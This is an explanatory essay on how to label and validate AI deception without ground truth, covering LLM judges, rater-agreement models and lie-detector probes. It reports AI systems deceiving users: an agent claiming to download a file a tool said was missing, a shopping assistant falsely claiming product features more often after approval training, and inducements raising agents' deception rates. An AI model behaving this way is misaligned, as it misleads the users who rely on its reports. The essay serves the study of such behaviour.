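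Arena has begun to measure some properties without relying on preference. Since 2026, its text and search rankings have included a factuality measure that extracts checkable claims from the answers and verifies them, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, an Iranian report on AI rankings. A model that wins votes with confident mistakes should do worse on this measure if the checking is accurate.

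In June 2026, Arena introduced a separate ranking for models that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It uses records of people's behavior as well as votes, such as whether they download the files a model has made or ask it to try again. In October, Arena added an "Alignment Index", based on the same kind of sessions, that covers unauthorized actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion".

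## Labelling deception when no answer key exists

Arena's Alignment Index covers "deceptive completion", and counting such behavior requires deciding which outputs were deceptive. Researchers often use a language model to judge this, then check a sample of its labels against people's. The human labels serve as the answer key, although there is nothing to check them against. Since the 1970s, statisticians have been able to estimate raters' accuracy from their agreement alone. This works well when raters make mistakes independently, but it can fail without warning when they share the same mistake.

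### Human labels as the reference

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, studied whether language models report less belief in their answers when they deceive. They used GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to find the deceptive answers. It read each question, the tested model's written reasoning and final answer, and a reference answer, then flagged responses that showed clear evidence of a deliberate attempt to mislead. Twenty-two student volunteers also labeled responses, 231 in all after the researchers removed the unclear ones.

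If the volunteers' majority label is correct, 94% of the judge's flags were right (its precision) and it caught 89% of the deceptive responses (its recall). The F1 score, a kind of average of the two, is 0.92. But the published figures imply that the volunteers called about 68% of the responses deceptive, so a judge that flagged everything would have scored 0.81. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.75, which is still good agreement.

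The volunteers and the judge used different definitions of deception. The volunteers were asked to label a response deceptive if it left the reader with a misleading impression, and not to infer intent. The judge had to find evidence of intent. One test prompt asked a model to describe a counterfeit luxury item so that customers would believe it was authentic. The model suggested stressing qualities that resemble those of luxury brands without naming any brand, and the judge flagged this as deceptive. The response could also be described as openly helping the user deceive someone else, and adding more raters wouldn't settle which description is right.

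Asad and colleagues also gave 600 responses to three more AI judges, with the same instructions. From the published agreement rates, it is possible to work out how many responses each one flagged:

| AI judge | Responses flagged | Agreement with GPT-5-Nano |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 50% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 70% |

One judge found half as much deception as another in the same responses. Asad and colleagues point out that agreement between judges doesn't establish accuracy, because these responses have no true deception labels. Their main result also depends on a judge's labels. They report that low belief detects unrequested deception with a score of up to 0.89, which is the chance that a flagged response looks more suspicious than an unflagged one. Strictly, that score measures how well low belief predicts GPT-5-Nano's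 flags.

### Ten raters and five raters

*Machine Bullshit* describes two human checks of an AI judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, which looked for four kinds of misleading language. In the first, 1,200 people each read one reply and decided whether it contained one of the four. Ten people judged each case, without seeing the AI judge's verdict. In the second, 300 people read the AI judge's verdicts and reasoning and said whether they agreed.

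The table below gives the results. Krippendorff's alpha is another measure of agreement that is 0 at chance. The third column gives the correlation that the Spearman–Brown formula predicts between the vote shares of two separate panels of ten.

| Kind of language | Alpha | Expected correlation of two panels | AI judge matched the independent majority | Majority endorsed the AI judge after reading its reasons |
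|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 0.69 | 70% | 100% |
| Paltering (true but misleading) | 0.11 | 0.55 | 70% | 100% |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 0.69 | 90% | 100% |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 0.24 | 83% | 100% |

The perfect scores in the last column are weak evidence that the AI judge was right, because people had just read an argument for its verdict. The researchers acknowledge that this probably swayed them. The independent ratings are better evidence, but for weasel words the majority label is nearly noise. The 83% match there mostly reflects how often the answer was yes, and Cohen's kappa is only 0.21. On cases where at least eight of the ten people agreed, the AI judge matched them every time, though those were the easy cases.

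Agreement on paltering may have been low because the raters saw only the user's question and the AI assistant's reply. Some of the assistants had private information, for example that a home automation device had connection problems, and the raters had no way to notice when a reply left it out. In another part of the study, the researchers could identify false claims without rater votes by comparing a shopping assistant's claims with a table of product features. When the table showed that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, one model claimed that the product had it 12% of the time before approval training and 68% afterward.

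In *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) similarly tie deception to a record. Their test covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. If a tool reports that a file doesn't exist and the agent says it downloaded the file, the agent has misrepresented a fact it was given. Twenty volunteers checked 100 cases, with five people judging each case independently, and the AI judge matched their pooled labels on 97% (95% confidence interval about 91% to 99%). Most of the disagreements involved agents that concealed something without stating a falsehood, which is again the kind of deception that is hardest to settle from a record.

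Labels of that quality are good enough for a system-level comparison. Pressure, rewards and other inducements raised the agents' deception rates by 42 percentage points on average. Assuming the volunteers' labels were right and the judge's 3% error rate held throughout, the judge's errors would explain about six of those points if they all fell on the induced cases.

### The Dawid–Skene model

All of these checks take the majority label as the truth and give every rater's vote equal weight. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed an alternative in 1979, for cases where several people had recorded a patient's answers and the records disagreed. Their model estimates the true answer and each rater's accuracy together.

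Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true answer. With two possible answers, the matrix can be summarized by a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate f. The model also includes λ, the share of outputs that have the property.

The key assumption is conditional independence, which allows us to multiply the probabilities of the raters' verdicts. As the review by Ibrahim and colleagues sets out, someone who knew the confusion matrices could then find the most probable answer for each reply. For a yes/no question, the odds that a reply is deceptive are

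λ/(1 − λ) × (one factor for each rater),

where the factor is h/f if the rater flagged the reply and (1 − h)/(1 − f) if not.

Weighting a rater's flags and passes separately captures information that a single weight for each rater would miss. If a rater flags 90% of deceptive replies and 60% of honest ones, her flag multiplies the odds that a reply is deceptive by only 1.5, but her pass reduces those odds to a quarter of what they were.

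In practice nobody knows h, f or λ. Dawid and Skene estimate them with a procedure that statisticians call expectation–maximization. It starts from a rough guess, usually each reply's share of "deceptive" votes, and repeats two steps:

1. Use the current estimates of h, f and λ to calculate the probability that each reply is deceptive.
2. Use those probabilities to recalculate h and f for every rater, and λ for the whole set.

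Suppose that the current estimates put Anna at 80% accuracy, Ben at 70% and Carla at 60%, on deceptive and honest replies alike, and that half of the replies are deceptive. Anna flags a reply and the other two pass it. The odds of deception are

(0.8/0.2) × (0.3/0.7) × (0.4/0.6) = 8/7,

or a probability of 53%. In the second step this reply counts as 0.53 of a deceptive reply, which Anna got right, and 0.47 of an honest one, which she got wrong. The researcher adds up such fractions over all the replies to get new accuracies, and goes back to the first step until the numbers stop changing. The procedure always improves the fit or leaves it alone, but it can settle on a solution that is only the best in its neighborhood, so the starting guess matters.

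In this example Anna's vote narrowly outweighs the other two combined, so the weighted verdict is always hers. If the estimates are right, that verdict is correct 80% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a simple majority of the three.

### Recovering accuracy from three agreement rates

We can work out Anna's accuracy without knowing any of the correct answers. The calculation takes only a few lines if there are two possible answers and each rater is equally accurate on both kinds of reply.

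Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong. Anna and Ben therefore agree on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of replies, Anna and Carla on 56%, and Ben and Carla on 54%. Now suppose that we know only those three figures. For each rater, let a = 2p − 1, where p is accuracy, so that a is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. If the raters' errors are independent, the agreement rate g of any pair satisfies

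2g − 1 = a₁ × a₂.

The three products are then:

- Anna and Ben: 0.24
- Anna and Carla: 0.12
- Ben and Carla: 0.08

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels Ben and Carla and leaves Anna's a squared:

0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36.

Anna's a is 0.6, so her accuracy is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 80%. Ben's a is 0.24/0.6 = 0.4, so his accuracy is 70%. Carla's a is 0.12/0.6 = 0.2, so her accuracy is 60%.

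But 0.36 has another square root, −0.6. If that is Anna's a, then Ben's is −0.4 and Carla's is −0.2, so their accuracies are 20%, 30% and 40%. Raters with these accuracies would agree with one another exactly as often as before. This second solution reverses every label, so the replies that were deceptive in the first solution are honest in this one, and vice versa. Collecting more ratings cannot show which solution is correct.

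Researchers usually choose between the two solutions by assuming that most raters are better than chance. That is reasonable for many tasks, but Wen and colleagues' readers were right only 41.5% of the time when judging arguments from a model trained on human approval. With such material, researchers who rely on this assumption could select the reversed solution and present wrong answers as right. Checking a few replies with known answers is safer. If the pooled verdicts in the correct solution are 80% accurate, choosing the solution that matches most of 11 known answers will be right about 99% of the time.

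The general problem, in which raters have separate hit and false-alarm rates, is harder. Three raters have six such rates, and λ makes seven unknowns. Their votes on a reply can form eight patterns whose shares add up to 100%, which gives seven independent numbers, just enough to solve for the unknowns. A researcher then has to count how often each pattern occurs, which takes more data than counting pairs. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) prove in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* that pairs can suffice if, for each answer, at least one rater hardly ever gives it wrongly. In a lie-detection panel, a rater who is almost always right when answering "deceptive" would be very unusual. Even with such raters, the result is fixed only up to a swap of the labels.

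Small samples also make these estimates unreliable. Over 200 replies, the 54% agreement between Ben and Carla could easily come out as 51%. The third product would then be 0.02 instead of 0.08, and Anna's estimated accuracy would be an impossible 110%. Two raters with the 54% accuracy typical of lie detection have a true agreement rate of 50.3%, and it would take about 190,000 shared replies to distinguish that reliably from the 50% expected by chance. Large panels reduce this problem because they contain many pairs of raters.

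The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the AI judges' accuracy. GPT-5-Nano agreed with GPT-5.6 Luna on 80.2% of responses and with Claude Sonnet 5 on 81.7%, and those two agreed with each other on 89.8%. If their errors are independent and equally common on both kinds of response, GPT-5-Nano is 85% accurate, Luna 94% and Sonnet 96%. I would not take the last two figures at face value, because those conditions may not hold.

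All the judges followed the same instructions and read the same written reasoning. If Luna and Sonnet share mistakes that GPT-5-Nano doesn't make, the calculation overestimates their accuracy and underestimates GPT-5-Nano's.

### When raters agree about the wrong thing

Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carla can't detect deception. They are suspicious of long replies, but length is unrelated to deception. Anna flags long replies and passes short ones 80% of the time, Ben 70% and Carla 60%. Their agreement rates are again 62%, 56% and 54%, so the calculation again gives accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%, even though each of them is right half the time.

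The calculation has correctly measured how well the three raters respond to length. The researcher calls the hidden feature deception because the question was about deception, but nothing in the votes confirms that. If the raters responded to length 95% of the time, their estimated accuracy would be 95%, and the researcher would be even more confident in a useless label. To find out which feature the raters are following, the researcher needs evidence beyond the existing votes, such as whether ratings change when a reply's length changes but its content doesn't.

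Some of the experiments with known answers show how far off the estimate can be. Jakesch and colleagues' profile readers were hardly better than chance, but the method would estimate their accuracy at about 63% from their slight agreement. A majority of 100 independent readers who really were that accurate would be right more than 99% of the time.

The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues had more real skill, but the estimate still exaggerates it. Their scores had a correlation of 0.63 with each other. If only the truth linked those scores, their correlation with whether the program was correct would be √0.63, or 0.79. The actual correlation was 0.49.

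Agreement is more informative for Russell and colleagues' experts. In the round where Expert 3 caught none of the machine-written articles, that expert agreed with Expert 4 on 29 of 60 articles, while the other three each agreed with Expert 4 on 50 to 58. A researcher without the answer key could have seen that Expert 3 was the outlier and given that vote less weight. The experts looked for different clues, so their agreement mostly came from the articles themselves.

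### Raters who copy or sabotage

Copying can distort the estimates badly even when only two people do it. Suppose Ben and Carla are both 60% accurate but always give the same verdict, while Anna is 80% accurate and works alone. Ben and Carla agree on every reply, and Anna agrees with each of them on 56%. The formula then gives Ben and Carla an accuracy of 100% and Anna 56%, ranking the best rater last because the other two always agree.

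A fourth rater allows a check for this. Four raters can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and if their errors are independent, multiplying the two pairs' values of 2g − 1 should give the same result each time. For the four AI judges, the products are 0.33, 0.38 and 0.31, which are close enough for sampling error to explain the differences. So there is no clear sign that one pair shares mistakes that the other judges don't make. However, the check would not detect a mistake common to all four.

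Once a researcher finds dependence, the simplest remedy is to count copying raters as one. More complex models give each reply its own difficulty, or add a second hidden feature that also affects the votes. With enough data, a model with two hidden features might separate votes about deception from votes about length, but the features would be unlabelled, so the researcher would still need known cases to tell which was which.

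A single saboteur does little harm. If Anna deliberately reverses all her verdicts, she agrees with Ben on 38% of replies and with Carla on 44%, and the calculation puts her accuracy at 20%. The Dawid–Skene model then treats her "honest" verdicts as evidence of deception, so her ratings are as useful as before.

A coordinated group is more dangerous. For example, a company's employees could join a public panel and agree to label its chatbot honest. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) proposes finding such groups from a table of how often each pair of raters agrees. Among honest raters, these rates follow a simple pattern because each depends only on the two raters' confusion matrices and λ. Coordinated raters can break that pattern. The method splits the panel into raters who fit the pattern and raters who don't, then combines the second group's labels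 into a single extra vote.

To know which group is honest, the researcher has to trust one particular rater or assume that most of the panel is honest. For a yes/no question, the method also needs at least five honest raters who do better than random and follow the Dawid–Skene model. In principle, five honest people on a panel of 100 could be enough if the researcher can identify one of them as trustworthy. But the proof holds only if the saboteurs can't see the honest raters' answers, and its assumptions would also fail if the honest raters all distrusted long replies.

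### When the consensus is the answer

Anthropologists have a version of this model in which agreement on a wrong answer is less of a problem. A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced cultural consensus theory in 1986 to study what members of a culture believe, such as which illnesses are contagious. The researcher doesn't know the culture's answers in advance and may disagree with them.

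In the basic true/false version, each person knows the culture's answer to a share D of the questions and guesses the rest with a coin toss. Their chance p of giving the culture's answer is D + (1 − D)/2, so D equals 2p − 1, the same quantity as a in the example above. Anna's competence would be 0.6, Ben's 0.4 and Carla's 0.2. The estimation is therefore much the same, but "competence" here means knowing what the group thinks.

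The theory assumes everyone draws on one shared set of answers. Researchers check this by looking for a single dominant pattern in the table of agreement rates. Raters judging deception could easily fail the check, because some may think leaving out an important fact is deceptive while others may require a false statement. The panel would then have two sets of answers, and averaging them could produce labels that neither group accepts. Researchers would learn more by separating the groups than by adding raters.

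This approach suits political slant. It can also show what a community means by "deceptive", but it can't show whether an airline's chatbot gave a customer the wrong refund rules.

### The surprisingly popular answer

All these methods give more weight to raters who agree with others, which is a disadvantage when only a minority knows the truth. Dražen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule for that situation in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Each person answers the question and predicts how other people will answer. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

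Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most others to say yes. Almost everyone therefore predicts a high share of yes votes, and "no" gets a larger share than predicted.

To see why this can work, suppose 35% of raters flag a certain kind of reply if it is deceptive and 10% flag it if it is honest. Majority rule would pass every such reply. Suppose also that raters know these percentages and think deception and honesty equally likely beforehand. A rater who flags the reply then puts the probability of deception at 0.35/(0.35 + 0.10), or 78%, and predicts that 29% of raters will flag it. A rater who passes it puts the probability at 42% and predicts that 20% will flag it.

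| | If the reply is deceptive | If the reply is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who flag it | 35% | 10% |
| Average prediction | 24% | 21% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | "deceptive" | "honest" |

Nobody is sure which kind of reply this is, so all the predictions fall between 10% and 35%. The actual share is at one end of that range, and whether it is higher or lower than predicted shows which kind of reply it is.

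In effect, the predictions supply a cut-off. If raters knew Bond and DePaulo's average shares of "lie" votes, 47% for lies and 39% for truths, and reasoned the same way, their average prediction would be 43% for both, which would give the researcher the best cut-off without needing an answer key.

Real raters are unlikely to predict so precisely. If they underestimate how suspicious other people are and predict 37% on average, the rule labels both the average lie and the average truth as lies. If they predict 48%, it labels both as true. An error of six points in either direction makes the rule useless here, although it would do less harm if the two vote shares were farther apart.

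The rule also depends on the minority having better information, which it may not have. Suppose that 30% of a panel thinks every chatbot reply is deceptive and knows that this view is unusual. These raters predict that 30% of the panel will flag an honest refund reply, and the other raters predict 10%. The average prediction is 16%, below the actual 30%, so "deceptive" is surprisingly popular and the rule labels an honest reply deceptive. The votes and predictions on that reply could be the same if the 30% had spotted a real lie.

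Ratings of other replies can reveal that some raters flag everything. These raters have equal hit and false-alarm rates, so once the Dawid–Skene model has enough replies to estimate those rates, their votes would no longer change its odds. The surprisingly popular rule, applied to one reply at a time, would keep producing the same answer as these raters.

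## Testing whether the pooled rating follows the property or an artefact

A researcher can't tell from votes alone whether a panel is responding to deception or only to length or tone. To find out, they have to change what the panel sees, who is on it or what it is asked, and check whether the ratings respond as they should.

### Why agreement proves little

In 1910 Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula for how reliable a measurement becomes when researchers average more of it. Let r be the reliability of a single rater, here the correlation between two raters' scores for the same outputs. The average of k raters then has a reliability of

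R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If the correlation between two raters, r, is only 0.05, the average of 100 raters has a reliability of 5/5.95, or 0.84. A second panel of 100 would put the outputs in much the same order as the first, even though any two raters hardly agree.

The variation in ratings has a part that all raters share and a part peculiar to each rater. With r at 0.05, the shared part is 5% of the total. Averaging 100 raters doesn't change the shared part but divides the other 95% by 100, to 0.95%. The shared part is then 5 out of 5.95, or about 84% of the variation in the average.

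The reliability calculation is the same whatever the raters' scores have in common. If they all respond to length, the panel measures length with a reliability of 0.84 and may not measure deception at all. Reliability only sets an upper limit on validity. A rating with a reliability of 0.84 can't have a true correlation above √0.84, or 0.92, with anything else, but that correlation can be zero.

### Clean baselines and shuffled labels

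The simplest test is to add outputs that certainly lack the property. For the airline chatbot, a researcher could mix refusals that a lawyer has confirmed as correct with the suspect ones and give them all to the same raters. If the correct refusals get about as many "deceptive" votes as the suspect ones, the votes against the suspect ones are no evidence of deception. If they get far fewer, the raters are responding to some difference between the two sets, but it may not be deception, because the correct refusals may also be shorter or more polite.

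The gap between the two sets could also be luck. A test with shuffled labels checks this:

1. Calculate the gap in average votes between the deceptive and the honest replies.
2. Deal out the labels "deceptive" and "honest" again at random, keeping all the votes on a reply together, and recalculate the gap.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and count how often a shuffled gap is as large as the real one.

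If that almost never happens, luck is a poor explanation. If it happens often, the panel hasn't shown that it can detect anything.

The researcher has to shuffle the labels among the units they were originally assigned to. Suppose that four deceptive chatbots and four honest ones each write 1,000 replies. The labels belong to the chatbots, and there are only 70 ways to choose which four of the eight are labelled deceptive. Even a perfect separation would therefore come up by chance once in 70 shuffles on average, however many replies each chatbot writes. A researcher who used the labels to pick the best cut-off also has to pick it again in every shuffle, because searching for a good cut-off improves the result even when the ratings are unrelated to the labels.

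Shuffling the deception labels can't detect an artefact, because it breaks the link between length and deception as well as the link between votes and deception. If deceptive replies tend to be longer, a panel whose votes only follow length will easily pass the test.

### Planted properties in matched pairs

A stricter test uses two versions of each reply, one with the property and one without, that are otherwise as alike as possible. Different raters judge the two versions. If the version with the property gets more votes in most pairs, either the property or something that came with it is affecting the ratings. If neither version gets more votes, the raters can't detect the property in that form, or the panel is too small.

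A hidden difference between the versions can make this test far too easy, as happened with automated lie detectors. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined eight published probes, which are small programs that read a language model's internal activity and predict whether its answer is true. They collected 8,916 answers from three models. Half came from the model in its normal role as a helpful assistant. For the other half, the researchers told the model to play one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. (They count a character's false statement as a lie, although a human rater might call it acting.)

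Most probes separated the true answers from the false ones well. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, and no true answer did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The researchers therefore placed the true and false answers after the same instruction. For example, the true answer about the shape of the Earth now also followed an instruction to play a flat-earther.

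The next table gives AUROC scores for one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B. AUROC is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen true answer as more truthful than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and anything lower is worse.

| What the researchers trained the probe on | Different instructions | Same instruction | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
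| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| True and false replies in the same context | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| A new training set, with truth set against obedience | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a further test, in which the researchers asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. The true answer was "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the false answer was "[11]", which follows it. Nearly all the earlier probes scored the false answer higher, so they were partly detecting whether the answer followed the instruction. Two other tests set truth against the probability of the text and against a character's private beliefs, and some probes failed those too.

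Human raters can't see a model's internal activity, but they may rely on similar cues, trusting a reply because it does what the user asked or sounds like a typical chatbot answer. In the original set of answers, the true one was the more probable text in 83% of pairs, so a rater who always chose the more probable text would appear good at detecting lies without knowing any facts. A researcher could test a human panel by pairing an honest reply about a refund that ignores the user's request for a one-sentence answer with a false reply that follows it. None of the panels discussed so far has been tested this way.

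Von Klinski and colleagues also found that a probe can pass every test for known artefacts and still fail. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the same instruction. It was probably responding to another cue that nobody has identified.

### Matching and adjusting for surface features

Researchers often can't write both versions themselves, but they can search existing outputs for pairs that are alike in length, topic and tone. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of generated video, researchers looked for real footage on the same topic as each artificial clip. A hundred people tried out 58 candidate videos and also rated how eerie and sensational they were. The researchers used the results to choose 21 pairs.

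If matching is impractical, a statistical model can estimate how much each feature contributes to the ratings, as Arena's style control does for length and formatting.

If the ratings still separate the two kinds of output after matching, the matched features can't be the whole explanation. If the separation disappears, the panel may have been following one of those features, but the property may also work through that feature. For example, if a chatbot deceives customers by burying the refund rule under five paragraphs, the length is part of the deception, and matching on length removes what the raters correctly noticed.

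### Editing out a cue

A researcher can reduce this doubt by changing one feature of an output and asking new people to rate the result. Removing an artefact should change the ratings of honest and deceptive outputs alike, while removing a feature that carries the property should make the two kinds harder to tell apart.

Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, did this with faces. They asked 15,016 people to tell real videos from deepfakes, in which software has replaced or altered a person's face. Nearly all the videos came from a 2019–2020 contest for detection programs. In these ten-second clips, unknown actors said uncontroversial things in ordinary places, so viewers had little except the picture to judge by.

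In the first experiment, 5,524 visitors to a website saw each deepfake next to the real video behind it. Of the 882 who watched at least ten pairs, 82% beat the 65% accuracy that the contest's winning program had achieved on its own test videos. For half of the 56 pairs, more than 83% of people chose correctly. Three pairs fooled most people, and a larger crowd would have been wrong about those too.

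In the second experiment, people saw one video at a time and moved a slider to show how confident they were that it was real or fake. The next table covers 50 contest videos, half of them fake. The crowd's verdict is the average slider position.

| Who judged | Individual accuracy | Crowd accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited participants | 66% | 76% |
| All website visitors | 69% | 80% |
| Visitors who watched at least ten videos | 72% | 86% |

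The winning program was right on 80% of these videos. More than a hundred recruited people judged each video on average. If their judgments had been independent and all videos equally hard, a majority vote among that many people with 66% accuracy would have been right over 99% of the time. Instead, the crowd misjudged about 12 of the 50. A crowd of about a thousand visitors per video still misjudged about ten.

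Groh and colleagues then altered some videos at random to interfere with how people normally see faces. They turned videos upside down, misaligned the two halves of the face, or put a black bar over the eyes. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| | Recruited participants | Website visitors | Winning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered videos | 65.5% | 67.9% | 81.3% |
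| Upside down | −4.3 | −5.3 | −12.1 |
| Face split and shifted | −6.1 | −7.0 | +1.1 |
| Eyes covered | −4.4 | −4.0 | −0.3 |

All the changes are statistically significant for people, but only the upside-down result is significant for the program. People lost about 22% to 39% of their advantage over guessing, so some of their information came from the face, where the manipulation was. This is evidence that their ratings followed the property.

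The study measured accuracy by the confidence people placed in the correct answer, so the crowd's average should fall by about as much as individual accuracy. A loss of four to seven points reverses the crowd's verdict only on videos where its average was already close to the midpoint.

Editing adds cues as well as removing them. An upside-down video looks strange even if it is real, and recruited participants were 9.1 points less accurate on real videos when they were shown upside down. Their accuracy on fakes did not change significantly. Suspicion alone doesn't explain this, because more suspicious participants should also have caught more fakes.

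The study also found a likely artefact. Some videos had a distracting object floating across the picture. The instructions told recruited participants that this wasn't a typical sign of a deepfake, but they still seem to have treated it as one. When the object was present, they were about 11 points more accurate on fakes and 3.5 points less accurate on real videos.

Giving every rater the same advice can also cause a shared error. After their first answer, participants saw the program's estimate and could change their answer. This raised individual accuracy on the contest videos from 66% to 73%. But for an added deepfake of Kim Jong-un, the program gave a wrong estimate with high confidence. After people saw that estimate, the share of correct answers fell from 56% to 34%, so the majority answer became wrong.

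Researchers can choose which cues to remove by asking raters what they noticed. In *Seeing Through Deepfakes* (2025), participants viewed videos and images showing several people and recorded which faces looked fake and why. The researchers then hid motion, surrounding faces, eyes or bodies from a new group of 20 participants. People detected more fakes when they could see these features, but the group was small for comparing four cues.

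### New systems and topics

To test whether a method transfers, a researcher sets the instructions, the cut-off and any weights using one system, then applies them unchanged to another system or topic. If the ratings still separate outputs with the property from those without it, they don't depend on a quirk of the first system. If the ratings no longer separate them, the problem may be the cues the panel relied on or the cut-off, and checking several cut-offs on the new outputs can show which.

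Automated detectors often fail this test. *Warning*, a 2023 study of fake speech, found that detectors had a perfect AUROC on recordings like those in their training data but only 25% on unfamiliar ones, where they often labelled real speech as fake. Individual listeners scored about 75%, and their pooled ratings reached 94% to 96%.

*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) reports a similar contrast with face swaps. The study compared 200 people with 95 detectors on a standard set of online videos and on new home videos of everyday activities.

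| Accuracy | Online videos | Home videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 74% | 78% |
| Several people, pooled | 89% | 93% |
| One detector | 61% | 54% |
| Detectors, pooled | 87% | 61% |

Each video received about six human ratings. A majority vote of six independent people with these accuracies, with ties broken by a coin toss, would also be right about 89% and 93% of the time. However, the researchers gave more weight to people who had been right about other videos, and five-point ratings carry more information than votes, so these two advantages could hide some shared error. The researchers also derived the weights from each set's own answer key, so this is only a partial test of transfer.

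Fully generated videos are harder to judge than these face swaps. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 18 real clips and 18 from three recent generators, including Google's Veo 3, and were right 60% of the time. If their judgements were independent and every clip were equally hard, the majority would be right on 97% of clips. The majority is unlikely to be that accurate, because people often mistook real clips of natural environments for generated ones.

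Viewers were right 66% of the time in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026). The researchers tracked viewers' eye movements and found that those who failed to spot a generated video looked more at areas away from the flaw. They probably missed the flaw rather than misinterpreted it. A researcher could test this by pointing new raters to the flaw and seeing whether their verdicts improve.

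Pooling can also reduce accuracy on new material. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) showed people 36 altered and 12 real videos from each of two collections. The altered videos had changed sound, changed pictures or both. Ten people judged each video, and a tie counted as "real". The overall accuracy of single judgements comes from the published error rates.

| | AV-Deepfake1M | Trusted Media Challenge |
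|---|---|---|
| Altered videos flagged, one judgement | 45% | 63% |
| Altered videos flagged, majority of ten | 28% | 56% |
| Real videos flagged, one judgement | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Real videos flagged, majority of ten | 8% | 8% |
| Overall accuracy, one judgement | 53% | 67% |
| Overall accuracy, majority of ten | 44% | 65% |

The two collections seem to have caused trouble for different reasons. In the first, the average altered video got only 4.5 votes out of ten. If every altered video had a 45% chance of drawing each vote, a majority would flag 27% of them, which is almost exactly the share actually flagged. The majority cut-off was therefore a large part of the problem. Under the same assumption, flagging any video with at least four votes would catch 74% of the altered videos and wrongly flag 17% of the real ones.

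In the second collection, the average altered video was called altered in more than six out of ten votes. If all the altered videos had been equally hard, the majority would have caught 71% of them. It caught 56%, which suggests that most people missed the same videos. Videos with both sound and picture altered were the hardest, and people called them real 58% of the time.

People who flagged a video also had to say what was wrong with it. In the second collection, when they correctly flagged a video with only its sound altered, they blamed the picture alone in 72% of answers and the sound alone in about 1%. They may have noticed that the lips didn't match the words. But a correct verdict with the wrong reason suggests that raters may be following a cue the researcher hasn't considered.

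### Other raters and unrelated questions

The next test keeps the outputs the same and changes the raters, as when Republicans and Democrats judged the same answers for slant. A researcher chooses groups with different biases, such as customers who were refused a refund and airline employees. If both groups find the same replies more deceptive, neither group's bias can fully explain the ratings. If they disagree, at least one group is responding to something other than deception, or the groups define deception differently.

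The last test checks discriminant validity by adding an unrelated question. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several properties by several methods and comparing the correlations. Suppose raters score replies for deception and for rudeness, and a researcher also checks each reply against the refund rules. The deception scores should correlate more strongly with the results of that check than with the rudeness scores. If they correlate more strongly with the rudeness scores, the raters may be answering both questions according to how much they dislike the reply.

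Different people should rate deception and rudeness, because someone who has just called a reply rude may also rate it as more deceptive. Unreliable ratings can also hide an overlap between the two by lowering their correlation. The researcher can correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If deception and rudeness scores correlate at 0.42 and each has a reliability of 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.42/0.5, or 0.84, which would mean the two sets of scores measure nearly the same thing.

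### An invented audit

This invented example shows how the tests fit together. An auditor plants deception in 200 of a chatbot's 400 replies. A hundred raters vote on each reply, and a majority decides.

| Replies | Number | Average share of "deceptive" votes | Flagged by the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and deceptive | 180 | 61% | 177 |
| Long and honest | 20 | 59% | 19 |
| Short and deceptive | 20 | 41% | 1 |
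| Short and honest | 180 | 39% | 2 |

The result looks excellent at first. The panel flags 178 of the 200 deceptive replies and only 21 of the honest ones, for an accuracy of 89%. When the labels are shuffled, accuracy is around 50% and almost never reaches 60%. A second panel's vote shares would correlate at about 0.83 with the first panel's.

The auditor then notices that most of the deceptive replies are long. To match for length, she keeps all 20 long honest replies and all 20 short deceptive ones, and adds a random 20 of the long deceptive replies and a random 20 of the short honest ones. The panel flags 21 of the 40 deceptive replies in this set and 19 of the 40 honest ones. Its accuracy is now 52.5%, and the gap in average votes has fallen from 18 points to 2, a difference that could be due to chance.

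To check whether length is the cause, she adds harmless sentences to the short honest replies and shows them to new raters. The share of "deceptive" votes rises from 39% to 58%, although the replies are as honest as before.

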